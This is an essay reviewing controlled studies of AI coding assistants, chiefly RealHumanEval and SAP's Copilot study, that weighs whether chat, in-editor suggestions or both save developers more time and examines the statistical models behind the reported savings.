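Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, ran a much larger trial. They built a website where participants could write and test Python code. Of the 243 participants, 80% were students, 11% worked in software development and 7% worked in AI. Three groups had suggestions, four had chat, and a group of 39 people had no assistant. Each participant stayed in one group throughout. The model behind the assistant also varied between groups.

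Participants had 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could and were not allowed to use Google or other outside help. The researchers drew on 17 tasks of three types: short algorithm puzzles, transformations of data tables, and changes or additions to existing code. A task counted as complete when the code passed hidden tests. Participants could skip a task after working on it for ten minutes.

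People without an assistant averaged 400 seconds per completed task. Mozannar and colleagues had planned for 50 people per group but got about 30, so for their main comparison they combined the suggestion and chat groups that used the same family of models.

| Model | Assistance | Change in time per task | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | suggestions or chat | −78 seconds (−19.5%) | 0.04 |
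| CodeLlama-34b | suggestions or chat | −64 seconds (−16%) | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | chat only | −60 seconds (−15%) | 0.10 |
| CodeLlama-7b | suggestions or chat | +10 seconds (+2.5%) | not given |

CodeLlama is a family of models from Meta, and the numbers give their size in billions of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. Only the GPT-3.5 result is statistically significant, and even that result is compatible with a saving anywhere from almost zero to nearly 40%. The GPT-4o figure is also weaker evidence than the others because Mozannar and colleagues added that group later, after the model's release, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

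Participants did not complete significantly more tasks with any model, even though the tasks they completed took up to a fifth less time on average. Those averages leave out much of the session. People completed 3.6 tasks at about six minutes each, or roughly 22 of the 35 minutes. Most of the remaining time must have gone into tasks that they skipped or had not finished when time ran out. An assistant could speed up the tasks that people finish and still waste time on the others. Mozannar and colleagues suggest instead that the session was too short for the savings to add up to an extra task, and they did see people attempt more tasks with an assistant.

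For each model, people with chat and people with suggestions took similar amounts of time, but participants rated chat significantly more helpful (p < 0.001). Average ratings were 6.9 out of 10 for GPT-4o chat and 6.3 for GPT-3.5 chat. A common complaint was that suggestions appeared too often and broke people's concentration, which chat users could avoid by not asking for help. The ratings may therefore reflect comfort more than speed.

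The type of task seemed to matter more than the type of assistance. Participants with either kind of assistant took 26.3% less time on data transformations and 17.1% less on changes to existing code, but 11.4% more on algorithm puzzles. Mozannar and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They did not report separate times for chat and suggestions for each type of task, so it is unknown whether chat did better on some tasks and suggestions on others. Chat users sent the most messages during data transformations. Most of those tasks gave participants only an example of the input and the desired output, so they had to work out the steps themselves.

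In the trial, participants sent 2.7 chat messages per task, averaging 105 characters, and copied code from about a third of the replies. CodeLlama-34b took about ten seconds to reply, compared with about five for CodeLlama-7b and GPT-3.5. The slower replies annoyed several participants, and one said that it was sometimes faster to rely on memory. The extra wait adds up to only 14 seconds per task, too little for a trial of this size to detect. Several participants also wanted shorter replies, with code and no explanation unless they asked for one.

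### Does chat or do suggestions save more time?

RealHumanEval found "similar" times for chat and suggestions, but chat could be moderately faster or slower without the trial detecting it. Task times varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 153 seconds. With about 30 people per group, a comparison of chat and suggestions for a single model has a margin of error of nearly 80 seconds in either direction, which is as large as the biggest saving in the trial. Combining the three models that powered both kinds of assistance would reduce the margin to about 45 seconds, or 13% of the average task time. Weber and colleagues had each person use both tools, which helps, but 24 people is still a small sample for detecting a small difference between them.

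The comparison also depends on how well each tool worked. In RealHumanEval, the chat assistant had no access to the code in the editor, so participants had to copy or describe the relevant code. Copilot's chat usually receives the open file automatically. The suggestions were also worse than Copilot's. Their length varied at random, some broke off in the middle of a function, and participants accepted only 11.3% of them, compared with about a third in studies of Copilot. Weber and colleagues used the real Copilot for suggestions but a different, related model for chat, so any difference could have come from the model or the interface.

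Researchers who assign a tool do not fully control how people use it. One of Weber's participants typed questions to Copilot as comments in the code, much like in chat. Another, who knew both kinds of tool well, pasted the task description into the file, let Copilot generate most of the program and finished in under four minutes, apparently without checking it thoroughly. Some participants used chat for single lines of code. These uses make the two conditions more alike and could hide a real difference between asking for help and receiving it unasked.

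Programmers can save time on short Python tasks with either suggestions or chat, but the experiments provide no good evidence that one saves more than the other. This is less certain for professionals, who made up nine of Weber's participants and less than a fifth of those in RealHumanEval. At SAP, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues found that employees were more likely to complete tasks with chat alone than without Copilot, but those employees chose when to use chat.

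Both experiments also used older models. The newest, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024, and Copilot now offers models more than two years newer. A better model can give usable answers more often and reduce the number of follow-up requests, which would help chat in particular because each request takes so much time. But better models did not always save more time in RealHumanEval. Chat users were 22.8% faster with CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), yet those with GPT-4o were not significantly faster than those with GPT-3.5. On tasks that take six minutes, the developer's reading and writing may limit the saving more than answer quality does. Neither experiment let participants use chat and suggestions together.

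## The SAP study of suggestions, chat and both

Professional developers in the SAP study had both suggestions and chat and chose what to use. In the main analysis, they took about 36% less time when they used only chat and 37% less when they used only suggestions. These figures come from a statistical model that holds constant the number of requests and the perceived workload, both of which depend on Copilot. When Brandebusemeyer and colleagues directly compared the group that always had Copilot with the group that started without it, they found no significant difference in task duration.

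### Two sessions and three workdays

The 22 participants worked at two SAP sites in California. They were twelve developers, eight senior developers, a quality specialist and a software architect. On average, they had five to ten years of experience and rated their own Java skills 4.45 out of 5. Most had used generative AI at work for six to twelve months. The analysis of the tasks covers 21 participants because one did not follow the instructions. *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same participants, dates the study to the second quarter of 2025.

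Each participant met the experimenter alone in a meeting room for one controlled session at the start of the study and another at the end. On three workdays in between, participants did their normal jobs and kept a log. The first session opened with questionnaires, a memory test and a breathing exercise, because the researchers were also recording heart rate and other signals with a wristband. Participants then did three practice tasks, one without Copilot and two with it, followed by the six main tasks in random order. After each main task, they filled in the workload questionnaire and watched a minute of nature footage. The second session had six new tasks of the same six kinds.

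Four of the six kinds of task were writing code, debugging it, documenting it and writing unit tests, which are small automated checks of individual functions. The researchers took these tasks from HumanEval-X, a public collection of short programming problems for testing code-writing models. They picked problems of similar difficulty, using measures such as the number of lines and the depth of nesting. The two non-coding kinds were summarising an email or a recorded meeting, and brainstorming ideas for team-building or livelier meetings.

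These tasks are easier than most professional work, as Brandebusemeyer and colleagues acknowledge. Each problem stands alone, so there is no large project to search or understand. The problems and their solutions were also public before the release of GPT-4o, the study's default model, so it may have been trained on them.

Half of the participants, group A, did the first session's main tasks without Copilot, while group B had it in both sessions. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues call this an A/B test but do not say whether they assigned participants to the groups at random. The design varied only access to Copilot. Anyone with access could use suggestions, the chat window or in-line chat, and could switch models. They could also switch chat from its default "ask" mode, which answers questions, to "edit" or "agent". The researchers do not report how often anyone used agent mode, so some of what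 they counted as chat use may have been agent use.

The researchers then labelled about 66 hours of screen recordings by hand. For each task, they noted how long it took, whether the participant completed it, and how many suggestions and chat prompts, including in-line ones, the participant used. They used these counts to classify each task's interaction type as no Copilot, suggestions only, chat only or combined use.

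SAP uses Copilot but does not sell it, so it had less to gain from a favourable result than GitHub and Microsoft had in their own studies. One of the three authors works at SAP, and a joint research programme of SAP and the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam, funded the lead author's work.

### The model of task duration

With 21 people and 12 tasks each, the researchers had at most 252 tasks to analyse. To separate the effect of Copilot from differences between people and between tasks, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues used a mixed-effects model:

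log(task duration) = interaction type + *s* × suggestions + *c* × prompts + task category + *w* × workload + participant + task + error

*Interaction type* is the term of interest. It shifts the log of the duration by one amount for suggestions only, another for chat only and a third for both, all relative to no Copilot. *s* is the change for each additional suggestion, and *c* is the change for each additional chat prompt. *Task category* allows debugging, for example, to take longer than coding. *w* is the change associated with a higher workload rating. The researchers put these ratings on a common scale, presumably in standard deviations.

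The *participant* and *task* terms make this a mixed-effects model. If one slow developer does twelve tasks, the twelve times are not independent evidence that a condition is slow. The model therefore gives each person a general speed and each task a general length, and it assumes that these follow a bell curve around their averages. *Error* is the remaining variation, caused by things like a lucky guess or a moment of distraction.

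Among the task categories, debugging took about 94% longer than coding (p = 0.015) and summaries took about 63% longer (p = 0.049). Neither difference remained significant after the researchers compared every pair of categories and corrected for multiple comparisons. Workload was more clearly associated with time. If the scale is in standard deviations, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with about 38% more time (p < 0.001).

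The model is additive, so its estimate of the percentage of time chat saves has to be the same for debugging as for brainstorming. It therefore cannot show whether suggestions work better for some kinds of task and chat for others.

### The estimates for suggestions and chat

Each estimate in the table is a value of *b*, so a positive estimate means time saved. The p-values are adjusted for all six comparisons between interaction types.

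| Interaction type | Estimate | Standard error | Time saving | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 0.44 | 0.120 | 36% | 0.0016 |
| Suggestions only | 0.46 | 0.159 | 37% | 0.0221 |
| Combined use | 0.223 | 0.170 | 20% | 0.5559 |

Tasks without Copilot took 342.6 seconds on average, or about 5 minutes 43 seconds. If the estimates are applied to that average, a task would take about 3 minutes 41 seconds with chat and 3 minutes 36 seconds with suggestions, so either would save around two minutes. These times are rough because they are based on a plain average over all six kinds of task.

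The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors are wide, running from 19% to 49% for chat and from 14% to 54% for suggestions. The p-values are adjusted for all six comparisons, and the same adjustment widens the intervals to roughly 12% to 53% for chat and 5% to 58% for suggestions. The one-point difference between chat and suggestions is therefore too small to be meaningful, and none of the three ways of using Copilot differed significantly from another. The estimate for using both together is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the two larger savings.

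Developers could not use suggestions to summarise meetings or brainstorm, so the estimate for suggestions comes only from the four kinds of coding task, while the estimate for chat also includes the other two. The model corrects for some categories taking longer overall, but if chat saves an unusual amount of time on, say, listing team-building activities, that saving still contributes to the 36% estimate for chat. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues do not give an estimate for chat from the four coding categories alone, which is needed to tell how much chat speeds up coding.

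They also do not say how many tasks fall under each interaction type. By design, the tasks without Copilot came from group A's first session, only about 60 tasks from ten or eleven people. Participants with access to Copilot may have done some other tasks without using it. The smaller standard error for chat suggests that more tasks involved chat alone than suggestions alone, which would make sense because suggestions could not be used for two kinds of task. But *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* reports that 14 of 20 participants used suggestions more than chat. Both can be true if that comparison counts individual interactions, since a developer can go through ten suggestions in the time it takes to write a few prompts and read the answers.

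Participants thought that suggestions and chat each saved time. In a questionnaire during the first session, average agreement was 4.5 for suggestions and 4.3 for chat, apparently on a five-point scale. Group A answered after only two practice tasks with Copilot, so these ratings partly reflect first impressions.

### Thirteen suggestions, six prompts

The researchers also plotted average task duration against the number of times a participant used Copilot. With suggestions alone, tasks averaged less than the 342.6 seconds they took without Copilot when participants used up to 13 suggestions. With chat alone, the same was true for up to six prompts. Beyond those numbers, tasks mostly took longer than without Copilot. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues conclude that moderate use improves efficiency and that excessive use may add overhead.

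Participants chose how many prompts to send, and a task that goes badly leaves time for more of them, so the numbers do not show that a seventh prompt is a mistake. Six prompts in 342.6 seconds is one every 57 seconds, including the time to read the reply and try out the code. Someone who sends seven or eight at that pace will have worked longer than the average without Copilot, whether or not the prompts helped. The same reasoning applies to suggestions, where 13 is one every 26 seconds. The pattern would appear even if every prompt saved time on a task that was already going to be long.

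The lead author's interpretation partly supports this. In *Developers' experience of working with GenAI*, a Hasso Plattner Institute interview about the study, Brandebusemeyer said that heavy use of chat indicates that problems with the code remain or that the developer needs further explanation. In that case, the extra prompts are at least as much a symptom of a difficult task as a cause of delay. Heavy use of suggestions, however, often reflected trial and error, with participants generating a lot of code and then deleting it, which could well waste time.

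The averages at the high end probably also rest on very few tasks. Fewer than 200 tasks involved Copilot, and the plots divide them by three interaction types and then by the number of interactions. One participant who got stuck could account for an entire point on a plot. Researchers could test for a useful limit by allowing only three prompts on some tasks, chosen at random, and any number on the others.

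In the same interview, Brandebusemeyer recommended, as a rule of thumb, using suggestions for simple coding tasks and chat for debugging, large codebases and non-coding work. This matches the participants' preferences, but the study did not test the advice, because under its model each interaction type saves the same share of time on every kind of task.

### Completed tasks and perceived workload

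With chat alone, the odds of completing a task were about 3.3 times as high as without Copilot (1.19 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.039 after adjustment). For example, if 60% of tasks would be completed without Copilot, chat would raise the share to about 83%. The unadjusted 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is about 1.4 to 7.9. Neither suggestions alone nor suggestions and chat together had a significant effect.

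The evidence on completion is weaker than the time estimates. The overall test of whether interaction type affected completion gave a p-value of 0.059, and Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe the comparison between individual types as exploratory. The model was also unstable because participants completed every brainstorming task, leaving no failures from which to estimate that category's effect. Completion rates for debugging, unit tests and summaries were significantly lower than for coding.

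The researchers used the recordings to sort tasks into "completed" and "partly completed/not completed". They do not say whether code had to pass tests to count as complete, whether there was a time limit, or whether the analysis of duration included unfinished tasks. If it did, the 36% for chat is probably a little low, because more of the tasks without Copilot were unfinished. For suggestions, there is no clear difference in completion to correct for.

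Suggestions and chat each made tasks feel easier. The NASA-TLX questionnaire asks for ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, each on a 21-point scale, and the researchers averaged the six. In their model, the score was about 34% lower with chat alone and 45% lower with suggestions alone than without Copilot (p < 0.001 for both). The performance scale runs in the opposite direction to the other five. Some participants noticed this only after several tasks and reported it, and the researchers corrected the affected scores by hand. Any participant who never noticed would have added some noise.

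The lower workload ratings also create a problem for the time estimates.

### Holding constant what Copilot changes

Measuring the total time that chat saves would require comparing tasks with chat to tasks without Copilot, regardless of the number of prompts or how demanding developers found the work. The model's 36% is instead the difference between a task with chat and a task without Copilot that has the same number of prompts and the same workload rating. No such pair exists, because a task without Copilot has no prompts. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues included the counts to answer a different but reasonable question, how the intensity of use relates to duration.

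The total saving can be worked out from the model if its other terms are put back. For chat alone,

*b* = 0.44 − *c* × *n* + *w* × *d*

where *b* converts into a time saving in the usual way, *n* is the average number of prompts in tasks with chat alone, and *d* is how far the average workload rating was below the rating without Copilot, in standard deviations. *c* and *w* are the same as in the full model, and *w* is 0.32.

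The total saving shrinks as the number of prompts rises. If tasks with more prompts take longer, *c* is positive, and the 0.44 leaves out the extra time associated with prompts. Tasks with chat then took longer than the 0.44 implies, whether the prompts caused the delay or harder tasks led to more prompts. The researchers do not report a value for *c*. In the plotted averages, savings disappeared after about six prompts, which would correspond to a *c* of roughly 0.07, although those averages do not hold workload constant. At that value, a task with two prompts would show a saving of 26% and one with four prompts a saving of 15%.

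The 36% understates the total saving because the model adjusts for workload. Participants found tasks with chat easier, and tasks they found easier took less time. If chat shortens a task by making it less demanding, the model attributes that part of the saving to workload instead of chat. The influence may also run the other way, because participants gave their ratings after the task, and a task may feel less demanding because it was over quickly. In that case, comparing only tasks with equal ratings removes some of the time difference that the researchers set out to measure.

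The two distortions bias the estimate in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown. With two prompts and a workload rating half a standard deviation lower, they would nearly cancel, leaving a total saving of 37%. The saving would be 21% with four prompts and a quarter of a standard deviation, and 46% with one prompt and three quarters of a standard deviation. Each suggestion probably adds less time than a prompt, and the reduction in workload was larger with suggestions, so their total saving may be closer to the published figure, or above it.

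The researchers could settle this by refitting the model without the counts and the workload rating. That would give the average difference in time between the interaction types, adjusted for participant, task and task category. It would not remove the effect of participants' choices, since tasks that needed only one kind of help may have been going well anyway.

### The comparison between groups A and B

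The cleanest evidence in the study should come from the first session, when group B had Copilot and group A did not. Before fitting their model, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues tested whether task duration differed between the two groups or between the two sessions. Neither difference was significant, so they analysed all the tasks together. They did the same in the extended paper.

How much this null result counts against a 36% saving depends on which tasks the test included. The researchers say they compared the group that had no Copilot in the first session with the group that had Copilot in both sessions. They do not say in the paper whether they used only the first session, and they refer to a supplement for details. Both groups had Copilot in the second session, so including it would roughly halve any measured effect.

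By a rough calculation, a test on the first session, with ten or eleven people per group, would detect a 36% time saving from Copilot access about 70% of the time, while a test on both sessions together would detect it only about 25% of the time. This assumes that people's average times vary about as much as they did in RealHumanEval, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in log time. The null result is therefore mild evidence that access saved less than 36% if the test used only the first session, but almost no evidence of that if it used both.

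Group B's members could also do some tasks without Copilot and use both suggestions and chat on others. The effect of access could therefore be smaller than 36% even if suggestions alone and chat alone each saved that much.

The lack of a difference between sessions is also surprising. In the second session, everyone had Copilot and had already done six similar tasks, and both should have made people faster. A long break between the sessions or slightly harder tasks could have offset some of this, but a large saving from Copilot would be easier to believe if the second session had been clearly faster.

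Pooling the sessions could make any benefit from practice look like a benefit from Copilot. The tasks that group A had to do without Copilot all came from the first session, while about two thirds of the tasks with access to Copilot came from the second, and the model has no term for the session. This is more of a concern because the participants were used to American keyboards and the study laptop had a German one, which swaps the Y and Z keys and has the curly braces used throughout Java code in a different place. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues explained the layout beforehand and expect no bias, since every condition involved typing. But developers type less when they accept a suggestion than when they write the same code by hand, and group A did its unaided tasks while the keyboard was still new to them.

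The design allows a better estimate than either the pooled model or the test between groups. Group A went from no Copilot to Copilot, while group B had it both times, so group B's change between sessions measures practice and any difference in the tasks. Subtracting that change from group A's leaves the effect of access. For example, if group A's log time fell by 0.45 and group B's by 0.10, access would have cut task time by about 30%. This comparison also cancels out any lasting difference in speed between the two groups, which matters with so few people. Neither paper reports this estimate, which would still not separate the effect of suggestions from that of chat.

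### On ordinary workdays

Between the sessions, participants logged 445 tasks from their normal work. For each task, they recorded the start and end times and whether they had used AI, and rated their productivity and cognitive load (how mentally demanding the task felt). They could use any AI tool, and the researchers encouraged them to use one for at least one continuous hour a day. They used AI on about 27% of the tasks. Most of these were what the researchers called development-heavy work, such as coding, debugging, testing and reviewing, where more than half of the tasks involved AI. The share was about 8% for meetings, messages and other activities.

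Across all tasks, participants reported higher cognitive load and higher productivity when they used AI. But the logged activities included breaks, so these differences could partly reflect the type of activity rather than the use of AI. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, from July 2026, therefore also compares development tasks with each other. Those with AI still felt more demanding, at 4.72 on a seven-point scale against 4.14 without it (p = 0.008). Productivity averaged 3.93 with AI and 3.72 without it on a six-point scale, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.275). Its confidence interval runs from about 0.2 points lower with AI to 0.6 points higher.

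Productivity ratings across all tasks may have been higher with AI because people used AI more for software development and also felt more productive doing it. The extended paper does report higher productivity ratings for development than for other work. However, its average productivity ratings for the three categories of work (4.57, 3.30 and 2.25) are almost identical to those for cognitive load (4.57, 3.30 and 2.23). The average of 4.57 for development is also higher than the averages for development tasks with AI (3.93) and without it (3.72), when it should fall between them. The productivity averages by category may be a mistake, so the explanation remains a guess.

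In September 2026, Brandebusemeyer and colleagues compared all kinds of work again, adjusting for the category and duration of each task. Tasks done with AI were rated about one point higher for cognitive load (p < 0.001). Adjusting for duration has the same weakness as the adjustment in the time model, because AI may change how long a task takes. If AI saves time, a 50-minute task with AI contains more work than a 50-minute task without it, and could feel more demanding for that reason alone. The 0.58-point difference within development work does not depend on this adjustment, so duration cannot fully explain the higher ratings.

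These results seem to contradict those from the controlled sessions, where Copilot was associated with lower workload. One possible reason is that developers turned to AI for their harder tasks. The researchers think this is less likely, because participants said they mainly used it for routine work, and suggest instead that writing prompts and checking the output add effort. Nobody rated the difficulty of the tasks independently, so the log cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. The session tasks were also much shorter, taking about six minutes, and came with a full description. Logged tasks averaged about 50 minutes and belonged to real projects, where supplying context and checking an answer take more work.

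In development tasks that involved AI, productivity ratings were higher when participants had found it helpful (4.00 against 3.27, p = 0.043), but cognitive load was about the same either way. The similar load would fit a chat exchange having a fixed overhead, but the evidence is weak because participants found AI unhelpful in only about a dozen of these tasks.

The developers' general opinion was more favourable than their ratings of individual tasks. Before the study, they tended to agree that AI reduces mental effort (3.59 out of 5) and agreed more strongly that it makes them more productive (4.32). Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that people may give too much weight to striking or recent experiences when making an overall judgement. The log has no comparable measure of time saved. Participants recorded how long each task took, but they did different tasks with and without AI, so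 the times don't show how long the same task would have taken the other way.

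## Why using both may not save more time

In the SAP study, developers saved an estimated 20% of their time on tasks where they used both suggestions and chat, compared with 37% for suggestions alone and 36% for chat alone. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because switching between the two takes effort, because both save the same work, or because developers mostly use both when a task is already going badly. Of these, only the effort of switching would be a reason to avoid using both.

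### Whether any saving was lost

The 95% confidence interval for combined use runs from about 43% less time than without Copilot to 12% more. Adjusted for six comparisons, it runs from 48% less to 24% more. Both intervals include zero, as well as the savings from suggestions alone and chat alone.

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that combined use lessens the benefits of Copilot, because only the savings from single use were significant. Their direct comparisons found no significant difference. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, shows why it is misleading to compare two results by their significance. Even if the true effects were equal, two identical experiments would produce a gap as large as the one between p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 more than a quarter of the time. The unadjusted p-values in the SAP study are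 similar, at about 0.004 for suggestions alone and 0.19 for combined use.

The two estimates differ by 0.237, which means that tasks with both took about 27% longer than tasks with suggestions alone. The standard error of this difference would be 0.23 if the estimates were independent, but it is probably smaller because both use the same tasks without Copilot as their baseline. Even if it were 0.15, the confidence interval would run from 6% less time with both to 70% more. The study therefore doesn't show that using both takes longer than using suggestions alone, but it can't rule out a large increase.

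The gap in the raw times may be wider than the estimates suggest. The model holds the number of suggestions and prompts constant, but a task with combined use has at least one of each. Judging by the plotted averages for single use, each prompt goes with roughly 7% more time and each suggestion with 3% or 4%. Three suggestions and two prompts would then be enough to cancel the whole 20% saving. The plot for combined use fits this. It shows slight savings when participants used Copilot only a few times in a task, and longer times than without Copilot when they used it more. So there may well be a difference to explain, even though the test between interaction types did not detect one.

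### Switching between suggestions and chat

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think that switching between suggestions and chat acts like a small interruption. The developer has to turn to a different part of the screen, approach the problem differently and decide which tool to use next.

Their best evidence is the workload questionnaire. Suggestions alone and chat alone each made tasks feel clearly easier, but with both, workload scores were only 12% lower than without Copilot, a reduction that was not significant. Workload was about 60% higher with combined use than with suggestions alone (p = 0.0064). These two groups of tasks are fairly comparable because both contain only coding work, since suggestions did not work for summaries or brainstorming. Workload was also about a third higher with combined use than with chat alone, but that difference was not significant.

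In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, one participant noticed during the study how much mental effort it took to manage several windows, tools and tasks at once. Another kept the editor and the chatbot in separate windows and copied and pasted a lot, and a third planned to turn suggestions off.

But a task can feel harder without taking longer. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), which Brandebusemeyer and colleagues cite, found this in an experiment on interruptions. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering emails. In two of the three conditions, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message, with questions either about human resources or about something unrelated. Excluding the time spent on interruptions, participants took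 22.8 minutes to answer twelve emails without interruptions, and 20.3 or 20.6 minutes with them. When interrupted, they made no more errors, but they wrote slightly shorter emails and reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose.

In contrast, Marsh (2010) reported in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* that interruptions lengthened tasks and did not affect stress. Neither experiment closely matches a developer opening the chat window, because the developer chooses when to open it and the chat is about the same problem as the code.

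Higher workload also can't explain the gap between 20% and 37%. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues write that using both probably brought no extra benefit because switching increased the workload. However, their model of task duration includes the workload rating, so it compares tasks that felt equally demanding, and the 20% already excludes any delay that goes along with a higher rating. Switching could account for the remaining gap only if it took time without making the task feel harder, or if the ratings missed some of the strain.

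Some of the effort that seems to come from switching between suggestions and chat also arises when developers use only one of them. Mozannar and colleagues noted in RealHumanEval that chat users have to move replies into their code. De Moor and colleagues point to the mental effort of going back and forth between acceleration and exploration, which can affect someone who never opens the chat window. Using both tools adds the effort of choosing between them and resuming work after switching, and nobody has timed that separately.

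### Saving the same minutes twice

Suggestions and chat can each write a missing function, but only one of them can save the developer from writing it. In minutes,

time saved with both = *S* + *C* − *O* − *K*

Some of the time that chat could save is time that suggestions could also save, and switching between the two takes time. Using both therefore saves more time than using suggestions alone only if the time chat would save on its own is greater than this overlap plus the time lost to switching.

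On a hypothetical ten-minute task, suggestions and chat might each save three minutes when used alone. If one minute of those savings overlaps and switching between the two takes half a minute, using both saves four and a half minutes. If all three minutes overlap and switching takes the same time, using both saves two and a half minutes, which is less than either saves alone.

The time savings from chat and suggestions probably overlapped a lot in the SAP study. The coding tasks were short, self-contained exercises, so once chat had produced a function, there was little left for suggestions to complete. On a large project, chat might find the cause of a bug in another file while suggestions speed up typing the fix, so the savings would be mostly separate. Using both could then be more worthwhile at work than in the experiment.

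There is some evidence that the savings from suggestions and chat did not simply accumulate. If each had saved its usual share of the time left by the other, their estimates would have added up to 0.90, a saving of 59%. That is well above the upper end of the interval for combined use (43%) and above that of the adjusted interval (48%). Overlap between the two would produce this shortfall, but so would losing a lot of time switching between them, or a tendency to use both on harder tasks.

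Overlap can explain why using both saved no more than 37%, but not why it saved only 20%. *O* can't be larger than the smaller of the two savings, so if developers lost no time switching between suggestions and chat, using both would always save at least as much as the better one alone. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues don't report how much of the finished code came from suggestions and how much from chat, which would at least show whether the two were doing the same work.

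### Using both because one has failed

Brandebusemeyer and colleagues report that developers mostly used both suggestions and chat because the first one they tried gave unsatisfying results. In the Hasso Plattner Institute interview, the lead author likewise said that combined use can mean the first choice was not the best one for the problem. If this is common, developers finish the easier tasks with one interaction type and use both mainly on the harder tasks, which would look slow even if using both helped a lot.

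A hypothetical set of 100 tasks illustrates how strong this effect can be. Without Copilot, 70 easy tasks take 300 seconds each and 30 hard ones take 600, for an average of 390. Developers use one interaction type on the easy tasks and both on the hard ones.

| Tasks | Copilot use | Time without help | Time with Copilot | Actual saving | Apparent saving against the 390-second average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
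| 70 easy | one type | 300 seconds | 210 seconds | 30% | 46% |
| 30 hard | both | 600 seconds | 360 seconds | 40% | 8% |

In this example, Copilot saves a larger share of the time on the tasks where developers use both suggestions and chat, yet using both appears to save almost no time. The saving from using only one appears 50% larger than it is. A researcher who compared the two apparent savings would advise developers to stop combining suggestions and chat, and following that advice would slow them down on the hard tasks.

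The task terms in the model of task duration would correct some of this. If the 30 hard tasks are hard for everybody, the model can estimate their difficulty from the times of developers who did them without Copilot. It then compares 360 seconds with 600 and gets close to the true 40% saving. The correction would be imperfect, because the study has only about 60 unaided attempts spread across the tasks.

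However, the same task can be easy for one developer and hard for another. Suppose the 100 tasks are instead one task that 100 developers attempt, and 30 of them misread the instructions or don't know a certain Java method. The task's general length is 390 seconds for everyone, so the task terms correct nothing. The participant terms don't help either, because these 30 developers might be quick on the next task. The workload rating would reflect some of their trouble, because being stuck feels demanding, but adjusting for it may also remove part of Copilot's benefit.

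Even when tasks are equally difficult, the way researchers label them can make combined use look slow. In a hypothetical example, every task takes 300 seconds without help, and developers always start with chat. In 70% of cases, chat works and they finish in 200 seconds. In the other 30%, they give up on chat after 150 seconds, switch to suggestions and need another 180, for a total of 330. The researchers would record a 33% saving for chat alone and a 10% loss for combined use, because only the successful attempts with chat count as chat alone and the failed ones count as combined use. Switching was still the right decision, since a developer who continued without help after the first 150 seconds would have needed 450 in total. Across all the tasks, Copilot saved 20% of the time.

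The workload result could be explained equally well by this or by the effort of switching between suggestions and chat, since harder tasks feel more demanding. Chat alone was associated with higher odds of completing a task, but using both was not. This could also be because developers used both on the tasks they were most likely to fail, although the completion estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

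Failed first attempts seem the most likely of the three explanations, because they follow from what the researchers saw and would produce a gap even if switching took no time. But the evidence is thin. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues don't say how many of the tasks in which developers used both tools began with a failure, which tool came first or how long developers tried it before switching. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* mentions that developers also switch because the demands of a task can change along the way. A developer might plan from the start to ask chat how a library works and then write the code with suggestions. Researchers could use the existing recordings to count these planned combinations separately from switches that followed a failure.

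### Trials that assigned several tools together

Researchers can avoid the problem of developers' choices by assigning several tools at once. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with 96 Google software engineers in June and July 2024. Half were randomly assigned to work with three AI features and half to work without them. One feature was code completion, much like Copilot's in-editor suggestions. Another, Natural Language to Code, opened a box in the code where the engineer could type a request, much like in-line chat. The third, Smart Paste, adjusted pasted code to fit the surrounding code. There was no chat window for longer conversations.

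The task was closer to ordinary work than the SAP tasks. Engineers started from ten files with 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that logged messages to Google's internal storage. They also had to update the build and test files, and the task counted as complete when all the tests passed. All but three finished. The average time was 96 minutes with the AI features and 114 without, and the difference was significant on the log scale (p = 0.038).

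The best estimate of the time saving is about 21%, after adjustment for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI tools. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more (p = 0.086). Without the adjustment, the estimate was 26%. The adjustment probably lowers it because 44% of the AI group coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and engineers who coded that much were about a third faster on this task. Random assignment can leave differences like this in a group of 96. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they were evaluating their own company's tools.

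The Google trial makes it less likely that having several kinds of help at once generally cancels the time savings. It can't show what each feature contributed, because no group had only code completion or only the request box. Code completion could account for the whole 21%, with the other two features saving no time or even adding a little. The 21% and SAP's 20% for combined use measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. The Google estimate covers everyone who had the features, however they used them, while the SAP estimate covers only tasks where a developer used both suggestions and chat.

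An experiment on map-making did compare using two tools together with using each alone. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people, two thirds of them professional data journalists, to reproduce newspaper maps by creating JavaScript programs. Each participant used three systems, with the order balanced across participants: a graphical editor that turned clicks and slider movements into code, Copilot's web chat with OpenAI's GPT-5, and the same graphical editor with a box for written requests. Participants had up to 30 minutes per map.

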